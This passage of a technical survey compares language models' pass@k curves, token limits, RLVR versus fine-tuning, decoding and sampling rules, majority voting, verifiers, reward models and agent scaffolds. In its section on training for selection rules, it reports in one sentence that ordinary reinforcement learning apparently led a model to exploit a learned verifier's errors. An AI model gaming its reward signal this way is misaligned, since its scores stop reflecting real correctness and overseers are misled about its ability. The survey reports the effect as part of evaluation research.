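In a single-author preprint from September 2026, Yang begins with a statistical problem in how researchers compare pass@k curves. They usually plot two curves and point to where the curves cross, sometimes with an error bar at each k. A crossing means the trained model is ahead at a smaller number of attempts and behind at a larger one, and separate error bars don't test whether both are true together. The estimates for 60 and 61 attempts also come from the same answers and are almost perfectly correlated, so they aren't two independent pieces of evidence.

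Yang's test compares the two models problem by problem:

1. For each problem, estimate both models' pass@k at every k up to the largest of interest, and subtract one from the other.
2. Average these differences over the problems to get the curve D(k).
3. Give each problem a random weight, the same one for every k, and use the weights to simulate how far the whole curve could stray by chance. Repeat this 4,000 times.
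4. Draw a band around D(k) that is wide enough to contain 95 percent of the simulated deviations at every k together.

The data support a crossing only if the entire band is above zero at some k and below zero at some larger k. Using one weight per problem preserves the correlation between neighbouring values of k. In one simulated case, Yang's method detected a real loss 22 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the standard correction for multiple tests.

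Yang applied the test to nine publicly available RLVR models with limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. The curves crossed visibly for six. Only one, a 7-billion-parameter model, passed the test. Its band went below zero by less than a tenth of a percentage point, starting at 114 attempts. Testing several models raises the chance of a false alarm, and none passed after a correction for this.

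Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence. Yang's test isn't an exact replication, since it used a different set of 1,000 problems and allowed those four models about 8,000 tokens, while Yue and colleagues allowed 16,384. The shorter limit probably mattered little for the three Qwen models, which rarely reached it.

Failing the test also doesn't show that the curves never cross. For ProRL at 16,000 tokens, Yang estimated that a crossing of the size seen in the data would pass the test only 14 percent of the time, even with 1,000 problems and 256 answers to each. Adding problems helps far more than adding answers per problem. For another model, about a million answers would give an 88 percent chance of detecting the loss if they were spread over 4,000 problems, but only a 49 percent chance if they were spread over 1,000 problems, with four times as many answers to each.

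### Token limits can create or hide a crossing

When a token limit cuts off a maths answer before its final result, the answer counts as wrong. Base models tend to write longer or less focused solutions than their RLVR versions, so the same limit can affect them more. Yang tested DeepScaleR, an RLVR model with 1.5 billion parameters, against its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits.

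| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Trained model's lead at 1 attempt | Lead at the most attempts measured | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (64 attempts) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 (256 attempts) | Visible, not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 (64 attempts) | Supported |

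The trained model's lead shrinks by more than half from the shortest token limit to the longest. It appears better at every number of attempts up to 64 with an 8,000-token limit, but with a 32,000-token limit it appears to fall behind somewhere between 9 and 33 attempts.

A token limit can also reverse the ranking at a single attempt. On two sets of programming problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL both beat the base model at one attempt with 8,000 tokens, and there was no good evidence that the base model overtook either of them with more attempts. With 2,000 tokens, the limit cut off half of the base model's answers and 61 to 82 percent of the trained models', and both trained models were significantly worse than the base model at every k up to 64. The token limit is part of the scaffold, so a pass@k ranking applies only to the limit used to measure it.

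Raising the token limit doesn't always help a model finish its answers. The base version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters failed to finish 78 percent of its answers with a limit of 8,000 tokens and 77 percent with a limit of 32,000. Its RLVR version stayed ahead through 128 attempts, and the lead grew from 26 to 38 points, but much of this probably reflects learning to end its answers.

### A few problems account for the late loss

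For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data and fixed the analysis in advance. Yang then drew 128 answers per problem from each model, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The last two columns count the problems that only one of the two models solved within 128 attempts. The final column is derived from Yang's other figures.

| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 | First falls behind | Solved only by base | Solved only by trained model |
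|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 | between 11 and 61 attempts | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 | between 12 and 63 attempts | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 | no supported loss | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 | no supported loss | 22 | 21 |

The reversal is therefore real for the two smaller models. Truncation can't explain it, because the limit still cut off 7.8 percent of the base model's answers and under 1 percent of each trained model's, which puts the base model at a disadvantage. ProRL's result is evidence against the idea that longer training removes the crossing, at least in competition mathematics. The two larger models differ from the smaller ones in training as well as size, so the table doesn't show that larger size prevents the reversal.

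All four trained models gained some problems and lost others, and the 1.5-billion-parameter models lost more than they gained. The losses fell unevenly on hard problems. The base model solved each of two problems from the same competition in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 and the other in none. When ProRL's answers were split into halves of 64, the first problem had 53 correct answers in one half and 52 in the other, so the difference between the problems isn't chance.

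Training that raises a model's success rate on some problems and lowers it on others can reduce pass@k even when the average improves. Suppose a base model solves each problem in a group with probability 0.01, and training raises half of them to 0.07 and lowers the other half to zero. The mean rises from 0.01 to 0.035, but pass@128 falls from 0.72 to 0.50. If training had raised every problem to 0.035, pass@128 would have been 0.99.

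Yang calls the problems that only the base model solved *locked*. They made up about 3 percent of the problems for the two smaller models, and leaving them out removes the crossing. That alone is weak evidence, because dropping every problem that the trained model lost is bound to remove its deficit at 128 attempts. The trained models' answers to the locked problems are stronger evidence. Over 99 percent of them reached a final result, and more than half gave the same wrong one. On other problems of similar difficulty, the most common wrong answer accounted for 32 percent. In about half of the locked cases, the trained model's most common wrong answer was also the base model's.

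In one geometry problem, the trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts; the correct answer is 179/250. It sometimes identified the overlapping regions that the correct solution depends on, then expressed doubt about that step and returned to the simpler calculation. Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution to each of nine locked problems. ProRL reached the right answer in none of 288 attempts when given the first 128 tokens, and in 17 percent of attempts when given the first 4,096.

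Some locked problems are very hard for the trained model but not impossible. In an earlier test, ProRL had 22 of them, and it solved nine when Yang drew more than 4,000 answers to each.

Training can raise the success rate on one problem and lower it on another, even when both start at the same rate. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.1 on both problems. On the first, the other 0.9 all goes to a single wrong answer, and on the second it is spread evenly over 90 wrong answers. Training that sharpens the model's preferences might square each probability and rescale the results to sum to 1. The right answer's probability then falls to 0.01 on the first problem and rises to 0.53 on the second. Yang derives a general version of this from the theory of RLVR, in which the reward for correct answers adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on both problems. A strong enough reward can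 offset the drop on the first problem, but the model has to produce correct answers before training can reward them.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

The public models differ in their base model, data and length of training. To isolate the effect of the training method, Yang trained five versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model. Four used GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that draws a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. These four versions differed in group size or in the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model. The fifth used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given solutions.

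Yang first sampled 256 answers per problem from each model on 3,000 new problems, then 4,096 more per problem on the 700 hardest. With one attempt, GRPO with groups of eight was 23 points ahead of the base model, and the fine-tuned version was 12 points ahead. The four GRPO versions fell behind the base model between 178 and 234 attempts. At 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the fine-tuned version solved 24 more. Choosing between GRPO and fine-tuning by pass@1 would therefore favor GRPO, even though it solved fewer problems at 4,096 attempts.

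The losses at high numbers of attempts are under 0.6 percentage points, and only the version with groups of eight passed the full test for a crossing. At 4,096 attempts, the uncertainty band of every GRPO version still included zero. The fine-tuned version's lead over the base model was significant at every number of attempts tested.

The number of different answers helps explain the contrast. In an earlier test with 256 attempts per problem, the base model gave 18.2 different answers on average, the fine-tuned version 8.6 and the GRPO versions about 4. The most common answer made up 51 percent of the base model's attempts, 69 percent of the fine-tuned version's and at least 83 percent of the GRPO versions'. The chess network similarly became narrower after training for play without search.

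The comparison is somewhat uneven because fine-tuning used reference solutions from outside the model, as distillation does, while GRPO had to find its own. The runs were also short, at about 100 updates. The earlier test had a limit of about 3,000 tokens. If the larger test used the same limit, it probably hurt the base model most. That would make GRPO's late loss more convincing, but it could also explain some of the fine-tuned version's lead.

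The deeper test also shows that extrapolating from fewer attempts is risky. Yang used the first 256 answers per problem to predict the results at 4,096 attempts, and the best guess had the wrong sign both for fine-tuning and for GRPO with groups of four. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 will both usually yield no correct answer in 256 attempts, but with 4,096 attempts, the chance of solving the first is 98 percent and the second 4 percent.

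### When a gain at one attempt must cost something

In a theoretical preprint from October 2026, Liu examines whether such losses are avoidable. Liu treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies shared across many problems, and training shifts probability towards the strategies that succeed most often. If each problem had its own policy, idealised training would never lower the success rate on any problem. Losses arise because reinforcing a strategy on one problem also changes what the model does on others.

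Suppose one method solves 80 percent of problems, another solves only the remaining 20 percent, and the base model uses each method half the time.

| Use of the common method | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (base model) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Liu proves that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If that loss reaches the problems the base model finds hardest, the base model is certain at large k to overtake the model with the higher pass@1. A developer can limit the loss by setting a minimum success rate for each problem. The 75 percent row shows the best possible pass@1 when every problem must keep at least half its original success rate. If no decline were allowed, the model would stay in the first row, with no gain.

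The theorem covers fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. If one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every problem, shifting probability to it causes no loss. Even when each problem has a best strategy, a loss is not guaranteed, because another strategy may be nearly as good on every problem. Nobody has shown that real models meet the theorem's conditions, and AceReason stayed ahead of its base model at all 128 budgets that Yang measured. This result could be an exception of the kind Liu allows, or the loss could appear only with more attempts.

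### Why pretraining loss can mislead

Developers often compare base models by cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over the text a model has to predict, where p is the probability the model gives each token. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that this loss can be a poor guide to performance after further training or repeated sampling. That performance depends instead on *coverage*, which measures how much probability the model puts on good responses. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n sampling to succeed.

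Suppose model C assigns a probability of 0.02 to the right answer on every problem, while model D assigns 0.5 on 80 percent of problems and one in a million on the rest. D has the lower average loss on the right answers, 3.3 compared with 3.9 for C. D also solves more problems with one attempt, 40 percent compared with 2 percent. With 256 attempts, however, C solves 99 percent of the problems and D solves 80 percent.

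The loss doesn't reflect this because it changes with every change in log p, while pass@k changes mostly when p is near 1/k. D's loss would fall if its probability rose from 0.5 to 0.9 on the easier problems, or from one in a trillion to one in a million on the hard ones, but its pass@256 would barely change.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless find that next-token prediction, the usual pretraining task, tends to produce good coverage. In their theory, coverage on new data improves faster than the loss does and depends less on response length. This fits with base models doing well at large k, although the theory doesn't predict where two given curves will cross. They also propose ways to choose among saved versions of a model by coverage, which would suit a developer who plans to sample many answers.

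### Training for many attempts

If a scaffold will draw k answers, a developer can train for pass@k directly by rewarding a group of k answers when at least one is correct. The derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k shows how this changes the training:

k · (1 − p)^(k−1)

A small increase in p, the chance that a model solves a problem in one attempt, raises pass@1 by the same amount on every problem. It raises pass@16 by 13.8 times that amount when p is 0.01, 3.3 times when p is 0.1 and 0.0005 times when p is 0.5. Training for pass@16 therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves and gives almost no weight to those it solves half the time, while training for pass@1 keeps raising p towards 1 on the easier problems. Yang cites Yuan and colleagues, who attribute crossings between models' pass@k curves to these continued updates on problems that have little left to add to pass@k.

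A new objective can't help when none of the sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of groups of 8 answers contain no correct one, as do 72 percent of groups of 32. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle, because standard RLVR has nothing to reinforce on problems at the edge of a model's ability. It proposes a curriculum to get past that edge, and judges success by whether the model can solve problems that it couldn't solve before with the same large number of attempts.

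Other researchers have tried adjusting each training update to how difficult the problem was for the base model. According to Yang, studies of such remedies report pass@k as single estimates or with separate intervals at each k, so they have not yet shown that a remedy stops the pass@k curves from crossing.

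## Choosing one answer by decoding rules, votes and verifiers

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, but a user usually needs one answer. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on competition maths problems. The model solved 22 percent with one attempt, and at least one of 32 attempts was correct for 60 percent. When a learned verifier picked one answer out of 32, it was right on only 26.8 percent of the problems, so it achieved about an eighth of the possible gain over a single attempt.

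How much of a model's pass@k a scaffold achieves depends on how it selects an answer. A majority vote succeeds only if the right answer is the model's most common one, whereas a verifier can pick out a rare right answer if it rejects the wrong ones. Changing the selection rule can therefore change which model performs better.

### The most probable text

*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step. This can miss the most probable complete text, because a likely first token may lead only to unlikely sentences. *Beam search* keeps n partial texts, where n is the beam size. At each step it extends all of them by every possible token and keeps the n most probable results. It stops when the best text is complete.

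The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) distinguishes two ways beam search can fail. In a *search error*, the search misses the text to which the model gives the highest probability. In a *model error*, the model gives a worse text a higher probability than a better one. Telling them apart requires the model's most probable text, which Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way to compute in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Every added token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation only becomes less probable as it grows. Their program could therefore safely drop any partial translation that was less probable than the best complete one found so far.

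A Transformer translated 2,169 sentences from English to German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, beam size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search produced good translations only because its search errors hid this model error. Larger beams made fewer search errors, but BLEU fell because the translations became too short.

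Multiplying word probabilities favours short texts. If each word of a good 25-word translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.00013. The empty translation is more probable than that if the model gives stopping immediately a probability above 0.00013. Dividing the log-probability by the length, a common remedy, brought translations back to about the right length. But on the shorter test that Stahlberg and Byrne used for this, exact search with the remedy scored 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search without it.

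Better search may also change how translation models rank. With beam search, the Transformer scored 30.3 BLEU and an older recurrent network scored 28.6. But the Transformer's most probable translation was empty for 51.8 percent of sentences, compared with 47.7 percent for the recurrent network. Stahlberg and Byrne don't report the recurrent network's BLEU with exact search, so a reversal is plausible but not established. A larger Transformer had both the highest BLEU, 31.7, and the fewest empty translations, 25.8 percent.

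These systems are now obsolete, but any system that looks for the most probable text has the same problem. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that choosing the most probable text is right only if every text except one exact string counts as equally wrong. Suppose a model gives 60 percent of its probability to a correct answer, divided evenly among 1,000 wordings, and 1 percent to a single wrong reply. Each correct wording has a probability of 0.06 percent, so exact search returns the wrong reply, while one random sample is right 60 percent of the time.

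### Greedy decoding and temperature

For most tasks, the choice is between greedy decoding and sampling at some temperature. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that greedy decoding generally does better than sampling on most of the tasks evaluated, and that performance was consistent across model sizes and alignment methods.

In *EVALOOOP* (2025), a test that repeatedly has a model write code and summarise it, 13 models lasted an average of 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. These averages don't show whether the models ranked in the same order under both methods, because some could have gained rounds while others lost them.

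In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) ran three models on four benchmarks, with both plain and low-temperature sampling, which gives 12 pairwise comparisons. Moving from plain to low-temperature sampling kept the two models in the same order in seven comparisons and reversed them in three. The other two were ties under plain sampling. In one of the reversals, the plain-sampling lead was only one question out of 500.

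The other two reversals were on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. With plain sampling, Phi-3.5-mini solved 19 fewer problems than either of two Qwen2.5 models. At the low temperature, it solved 10 more than one and 12 more than the other. Phi was instruction-tuned and the Qwen models were base models, which may explain why temperature affected them differently. Three models are too few to estimate how often such reversals happen, but the model that scores better at one temperature can be the wrong choice at another. The chess networks fine-tuned to play without search were similarly sensitive to the sampling rule.

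### A sampler that favours probable answers

Karan and Du asked how much of the gain from reinforcement learning a better sampler could deliver without training. Their method, *power sampling*, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and draws an answer from the resulting distribution. Low-temperature sampling instead raises the probability of each token to that power, and the two methods can favour different answers.

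Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 0.4, while another leads to three different answers with a probability of 0.2 each. Plain sampling chooses the first opening 40 percent of the time. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling compares the openings' totals:

0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴) = 0.16

Power sampling compares the complete answers:

0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 3 × 0.2⁴) = 0.84

Low temperature therefore lowers the chance of sampling the most probable answer from 40 percent to 16 percent, while power sampling raises it. Karan and Du argue that this difference matters for reasoning, where an opening can look likely on average but lead only to unlikely continuations.

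No program can list all possible answers, so they approximate the distribution with a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method:

1. Extend the answer by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and regenerate everything after it.
3. Compare the new version with the old one. Accept it if the model's probabilities favour it, after correcting for how likely the sampler was to propose each version. Otherwise, accept it only some of the time.
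4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

The comparison uses only the model's own probabilities, without a verifier. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one final answer. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and the last column is for versions of the models trained with GRPO on similar problems.

| Model and benchmark | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
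|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling closed about 87 percent of the gap between the base and GRPO versions of each Qwen model. But lowering the temperature alone closed two thirds of the gap for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and more than half for Qwen2.5-7B, so much of GRPO's apparent advantage came from comparing it with a poor way of sampling the base model. On HumanEval, power sampling beat GRPO for all three models. GRPO had made Phi worse at programming, so the 60-point gap for Phi is weak evidence of the sampler's quality.

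The base and trained models ran in different scaffolds, so these results are not ranking reversals. A fair ranking would also require the trained models' results with power sampling. The scaffolds also use different amounts of compute. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as standard sampling on MATH500.

Power sampling also kept answers varied. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than the GRPO version's for every k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at large k.

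Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the method needs. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the original resamples at poorly chosen positions, because the power distribution differs from the model's own mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain. They concentrate the resampling at those points. *Power-SMC* (2026) builds several answers in parallel and reports results at least as good as the original's in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, at 7 to 40 times the speed.

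The gain may not extend to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the original power sampling method to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a difficult school competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling solved 13.75 percent, compared with 13.33 for greedy decoding and 9.58 for sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On 90 problems from earlier years, power sampling and ordinary sampling both solved 10.00 percent, and greedy decoding solved 11.11. Power sampling also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 percent. The tests used a higher token limit than Karan and Du's but the same number of blocks, so each block was longer, and ten rounds of resampling may have been too few.

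### Majority voting

Majority voting samples several answers from a model and returns the most common one. The vote's accuracy depends on how often the model is right and how its wrong answers are distributed.

Suppose model A solves a problem 30 percent of the time and splits the other 70 percent evenly among 14 wrong answers. Model B is right 45 percent of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the remaining 5 percent of the time. The table shows the chance that a vote returns the right answer, with ties broken at random.

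| Answers drawn | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

B is better with one attempt, but A overtakes it at five. A's right answer is six times as common as any of its wrong ones, so more votes make that answer almost certain to win. More votes make B worse because its most common answer is wrong. Pass@k can also reverse rankings, but on this problem it would keep B ahead of A at every number of attempts.

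As the number of votes grows, a model's score on a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which its most common answer is right. On the other problems, voting eventually loses the correct answers that single attempts sometimes give. Suppose a model is right 85 percent of the time on half of the problems and 40 percent of the time on the rest, and its wrong attempts at a problem all give the same answer. Its accuracy is 62.5 percent with one attempt and 64.6 percent with a vote of three, but only 51 percent with a vote of 101.

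*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) lists this among the known weaknesses of voting, citing earlier work. Voting also needs many samples when a question has many possible answers, and it is hard to apply where answers can't be matched exactly, as with essays.

The same training that narrows a model's answers also reduces how many of them a vote would change. In Yang's comparison of training methods, about half of the base model's single answers differed from its most common answer, compared with at most 17 percent for the GRPO versions. Voting would change only those answers. Whether the changes help depends on how often the most common answer is right.

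### The limit that false positives set

A verifier can find a right answer that is far from the most common, but it may also accept a wrong one. Suppose a scaffold draws answers until the verifier accepts one. On a given problem, let p be the chance that an attempt is right, c the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt ends the process with a right answer with probability pc and with a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that the accepted answer is right is therefore

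pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't make the accepted answer more reliable, because the formula doesn't include the number of attempts. If f is zero, as with a proof checker, every accepted answer is right. If the verifier accepts all right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, an accepted answer is right 90 percent of the time when p is 0.3, but only 17 percent of the time when p is 0.01. An imperfect verifier is therefore least reliable on the hard problems that account for most of the late gains in pass@k.

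Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this using values they had measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58 percent of the problems are easy, with an 87 percent chance of success per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13 percent chance. The verifier accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones.

| Attempt | Problems that end with a right answer | Problems that end with a wrong answer |
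|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| All attempts, without limit | 71.6% | 28.4% |

Pass@k would approach 100 percent here, but unlimited resampling reaches only 71.6 percent. From the third attempt on, a newly accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right, because most of the problems that still have no accepted answer are hard. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the program should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the program shouldn't use this model at all.

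### Weaker models with more attempts

Stroebl and colleagues tested whether weaker models can make up for their weakness with more attempts. They used two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, that have both a short and an extended test suite for each problem. The short suite served as the verifier, and the extended suite determined whether an accepted program was correct. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

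Across several model families, the weaker a model was on single attempts, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. For many of the weaker models, even unlimited resampling would not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested. With smaller penalties, the Code Llama models benefited from many more attempts.

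Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the problems less well and write fragile programs that pass because of gaps in the tests. The formula gives a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. Even if the verifier accepts the same share of every model's wrong programs, a larger share of the accepted programs will be wrong for a model with a lower p.

An imperfect verifier tends to preserve the ranking from single attempts, whereas a perfect one can eliminate a stronger model's lead. Song and colleagues reported that best-of-n sampling let smaller models match or surpass larger ones such as GPT-4-Turbo. Stroebl and colleagues' results suggest that such gains would be smaller when the selector accepts convincing wrong answers. They would not have seen the difference if they had used the short tests both to select programs and to grade them.

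Their evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, short programs, and tests written by people. Tests written by a language model could also reject correct programs, and stronger models might write better tests as well as better programs.

### Does a reward model's accuracy predict its usefulness?

Many tasks have no tests, so the selector is a *reward model*, a model trained on comparisons between answers to score individual answers. In best-of-n sampling, the scaffold keeps the highest-scoring answer. Reward models also have standalone scores, usually the share of benchmark questions on which they rate the better answer higher.

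*RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), provides the most extensive evidence that these scores carry over. In most parts of their benchmark, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. They also had 113 reward models each choose from 16 candidate answers on seven other tests. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its choices. An earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), also found that higher-scoring reward models brought larger best-of-n gains in programming and maths.

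A correlation of 0.87 is high enough to help avoid bad reward models but too low to choose reliably between good ones. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the reward model with the higher benchmark score is the more useful one about 89 percent of the time when the two scores are one standard deviation apart, but only 62 percent when they are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. All the candidate answers came from one model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, so the study doesn't show whether the reward models would rank in the same order on another model's answers.

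Benchmark accuracy is a weaker guide when developers use the reward model for training. In a synthetic setting, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the trained model's performance (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*). *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one possible reason, which is that benchmark answers may differ from those the model in training writes. When Malik and colleagues trained Tulu with 17 reward models, those with scores between 49.8 and 68.5 gave similarly good results. Some of the top scorers gave much worse results because they derived from a different model than the one in training.

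Results on two benchmarks of personal or varied preferences are also less encouraging for best-of-n. In *RMGAP* (2026), the strongest reward model picked the best of four answers only 49 percent of the time. The figure is low partly because the best answer has to win three comparisons. A reward model that gets 70 percent of comparisons right would pick the best answer 34 percent of the time if its errors were independent.

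In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), Spearman's rank correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-n results was 0.26 for the new benchmark and 0.09 for two older ones. All the reported Spearman correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six reward models were ranked. If the sample was that small, even 0.26 is indistinguishable from chance. These results are a reason not to assume that the high correlation for facts, maths and programming extends to matters of taste, but they don't show that it doesn't.

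### Judging answers step by step

A *process reward model* scores partial answers, so a search can drop a bad line of reasoning before completing it. This is similar to how game search uses value estimates, and it is also vulnerable to errors that the search repeats.

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, so the whole solution is right 35 percent of the time. If a judge accepts all right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, checking complete solutions raises accuracy to 84 percent. If the judge has the same error rates for single steps, each accepted step is right with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01), or 0.989, and the whole solution is right 90 percent of the time. But a step may be harder to judge before its consequences are visible. If the judge accepts 30 percent of wrong steps, accuracy falls to 72 percent, and checking only complete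 solutions is better.

The ranking of models can also depend on the judge. Suppose model A is right 50 percent of the time and model B 40 percent. Judge X accepts 2 percent of A's wrong answers and 20 percent of B's, while judge Y accepts 30 percent of A's and 5 percent of B's. The table shows how often an accepted answer is right.

| | Alone | With judge X | With judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 98% | 77% |
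| Model B | 40% | 77% | 93% |

Which model is better to search with depends on the judge, and neither judge is better in general. Testing the judge on other models' answers would not reveal this. Tulu's training results similarly depended on where the reward model came from.

Models are more likely to keep their standalone order when a nearly perfect judge chooses among their answers. *CADENA* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a three-dimensional object as a sequence of design operations. At each operation, the search draws 12 candidates, runs them and keeps the one whose result overlaps most with the target object. The version trained on examples and then with reinforcement learning beat the version trained on examples alone, both with greedy decoding and with this search. The search helped most where greedy decoding was weakest. On one dataset, it cut the weaker version's invalid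 outputs from 12.04 to 0.36 percent, while on another it raised the stronger version's score only from 97.0 to 97.4.

### Training for the selection rule

A developer who knows the selection rule in advance can train the model for it. Chow and colleagues did this for best-of-n by drawing 32 answers during training, having a selector choose one, and rewarding the model based on whether that answer was right. In one version, the selector was the same learned verifier that would choose answers at inference. In another, it was the true reward, which always picks a right answer if there is one.

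Training with the learned verifier raised Gemma 2B's best-of-32 accuracy on the maths problems from 26.8 to 30.8 percent. It also raised single-attempt accuracy from 22 to 26 percent, so most of the gain was present without selection. Training with the true reward raised pass@32 from 60.0 to 67.0 percent.

How these two versions compare depends on the selector. The version trained with the learned verifier was substantially better when that verifier chose the answer, but its pass@32 was not significantly higher than the original model's. Training for pass@k prepares a model for a perfect selector, but a model used with an imperfect selector also has to avoid the mistakes that selector tends to accept.

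Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards single answers, did worse than either. It performed poorly at best-of-32 when the learned verifier supplied the reward, probably because the model learned to exploit the verifier's errors. On HumanEval, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@16 from 61.6 to 59.8 percent, while the best of the new methods raised it to 67.1 percent. HumanEval has 164 problems, so these changes are a loss of about three problems and a gain of about nine.

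The best temperature for Gemma 2B also depended on the selector. With a perfect selector, higher temperatures helped as the number of samples grew, because more varied answers were more likely to include a right one. With the learned verifier, lower temperatures were generally better, and at high temperatures accuracy fell as the number of samples rose. Chow and colleagues attribute this drop to the verifier, which sometimes gave its highest score to one of the additional bad answers.

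## Capability rankings under agent scaffolds

An agent scaffold feeds the results of a model's actions back to it, whereas best-of-n sampling only selects among finished answers. A model's rank under an agent scaffold therefore also depends on how well it uses those results and how the scaffold presents them.

### What each part of a scaffold does

| Part | What it supplies | What the model still has to do |
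|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search, calculation, access to files | Pick the right tool and write the call in the expected format |
| Context management | A record of earlier steps, cut or summarised when it gets long | Write useful notes and find what matters in the record |
| Retries | Another try after a failed call | Read the error and change the next action |
| Planners and sub-agents | A division of the task, or a second opinion on a step | Write a sound plan and drop it if it fails |
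| Stopping rules | A limit on turns, tokens or time | Judge when the work is finished |

Scaffold components that replace an ability help most when the model lacks it, while components that rely on an ability, such as retries, help most when the model already has it. Retries can also reverse the ranking of two models.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each step right with probability q. If the scaffold reports errors and allows one more try, and the model repairs a failed step with probability r, it completes the task with probability

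(q + (1 − q) · r)²⁰

| | Right first time (q) | Repairs an error (r) | Task success without retries | With retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.98 | 0.2 | 67% | 72% |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.9 | 36% | 90% |

A standalone test mostly measures q, so it would favour model A.

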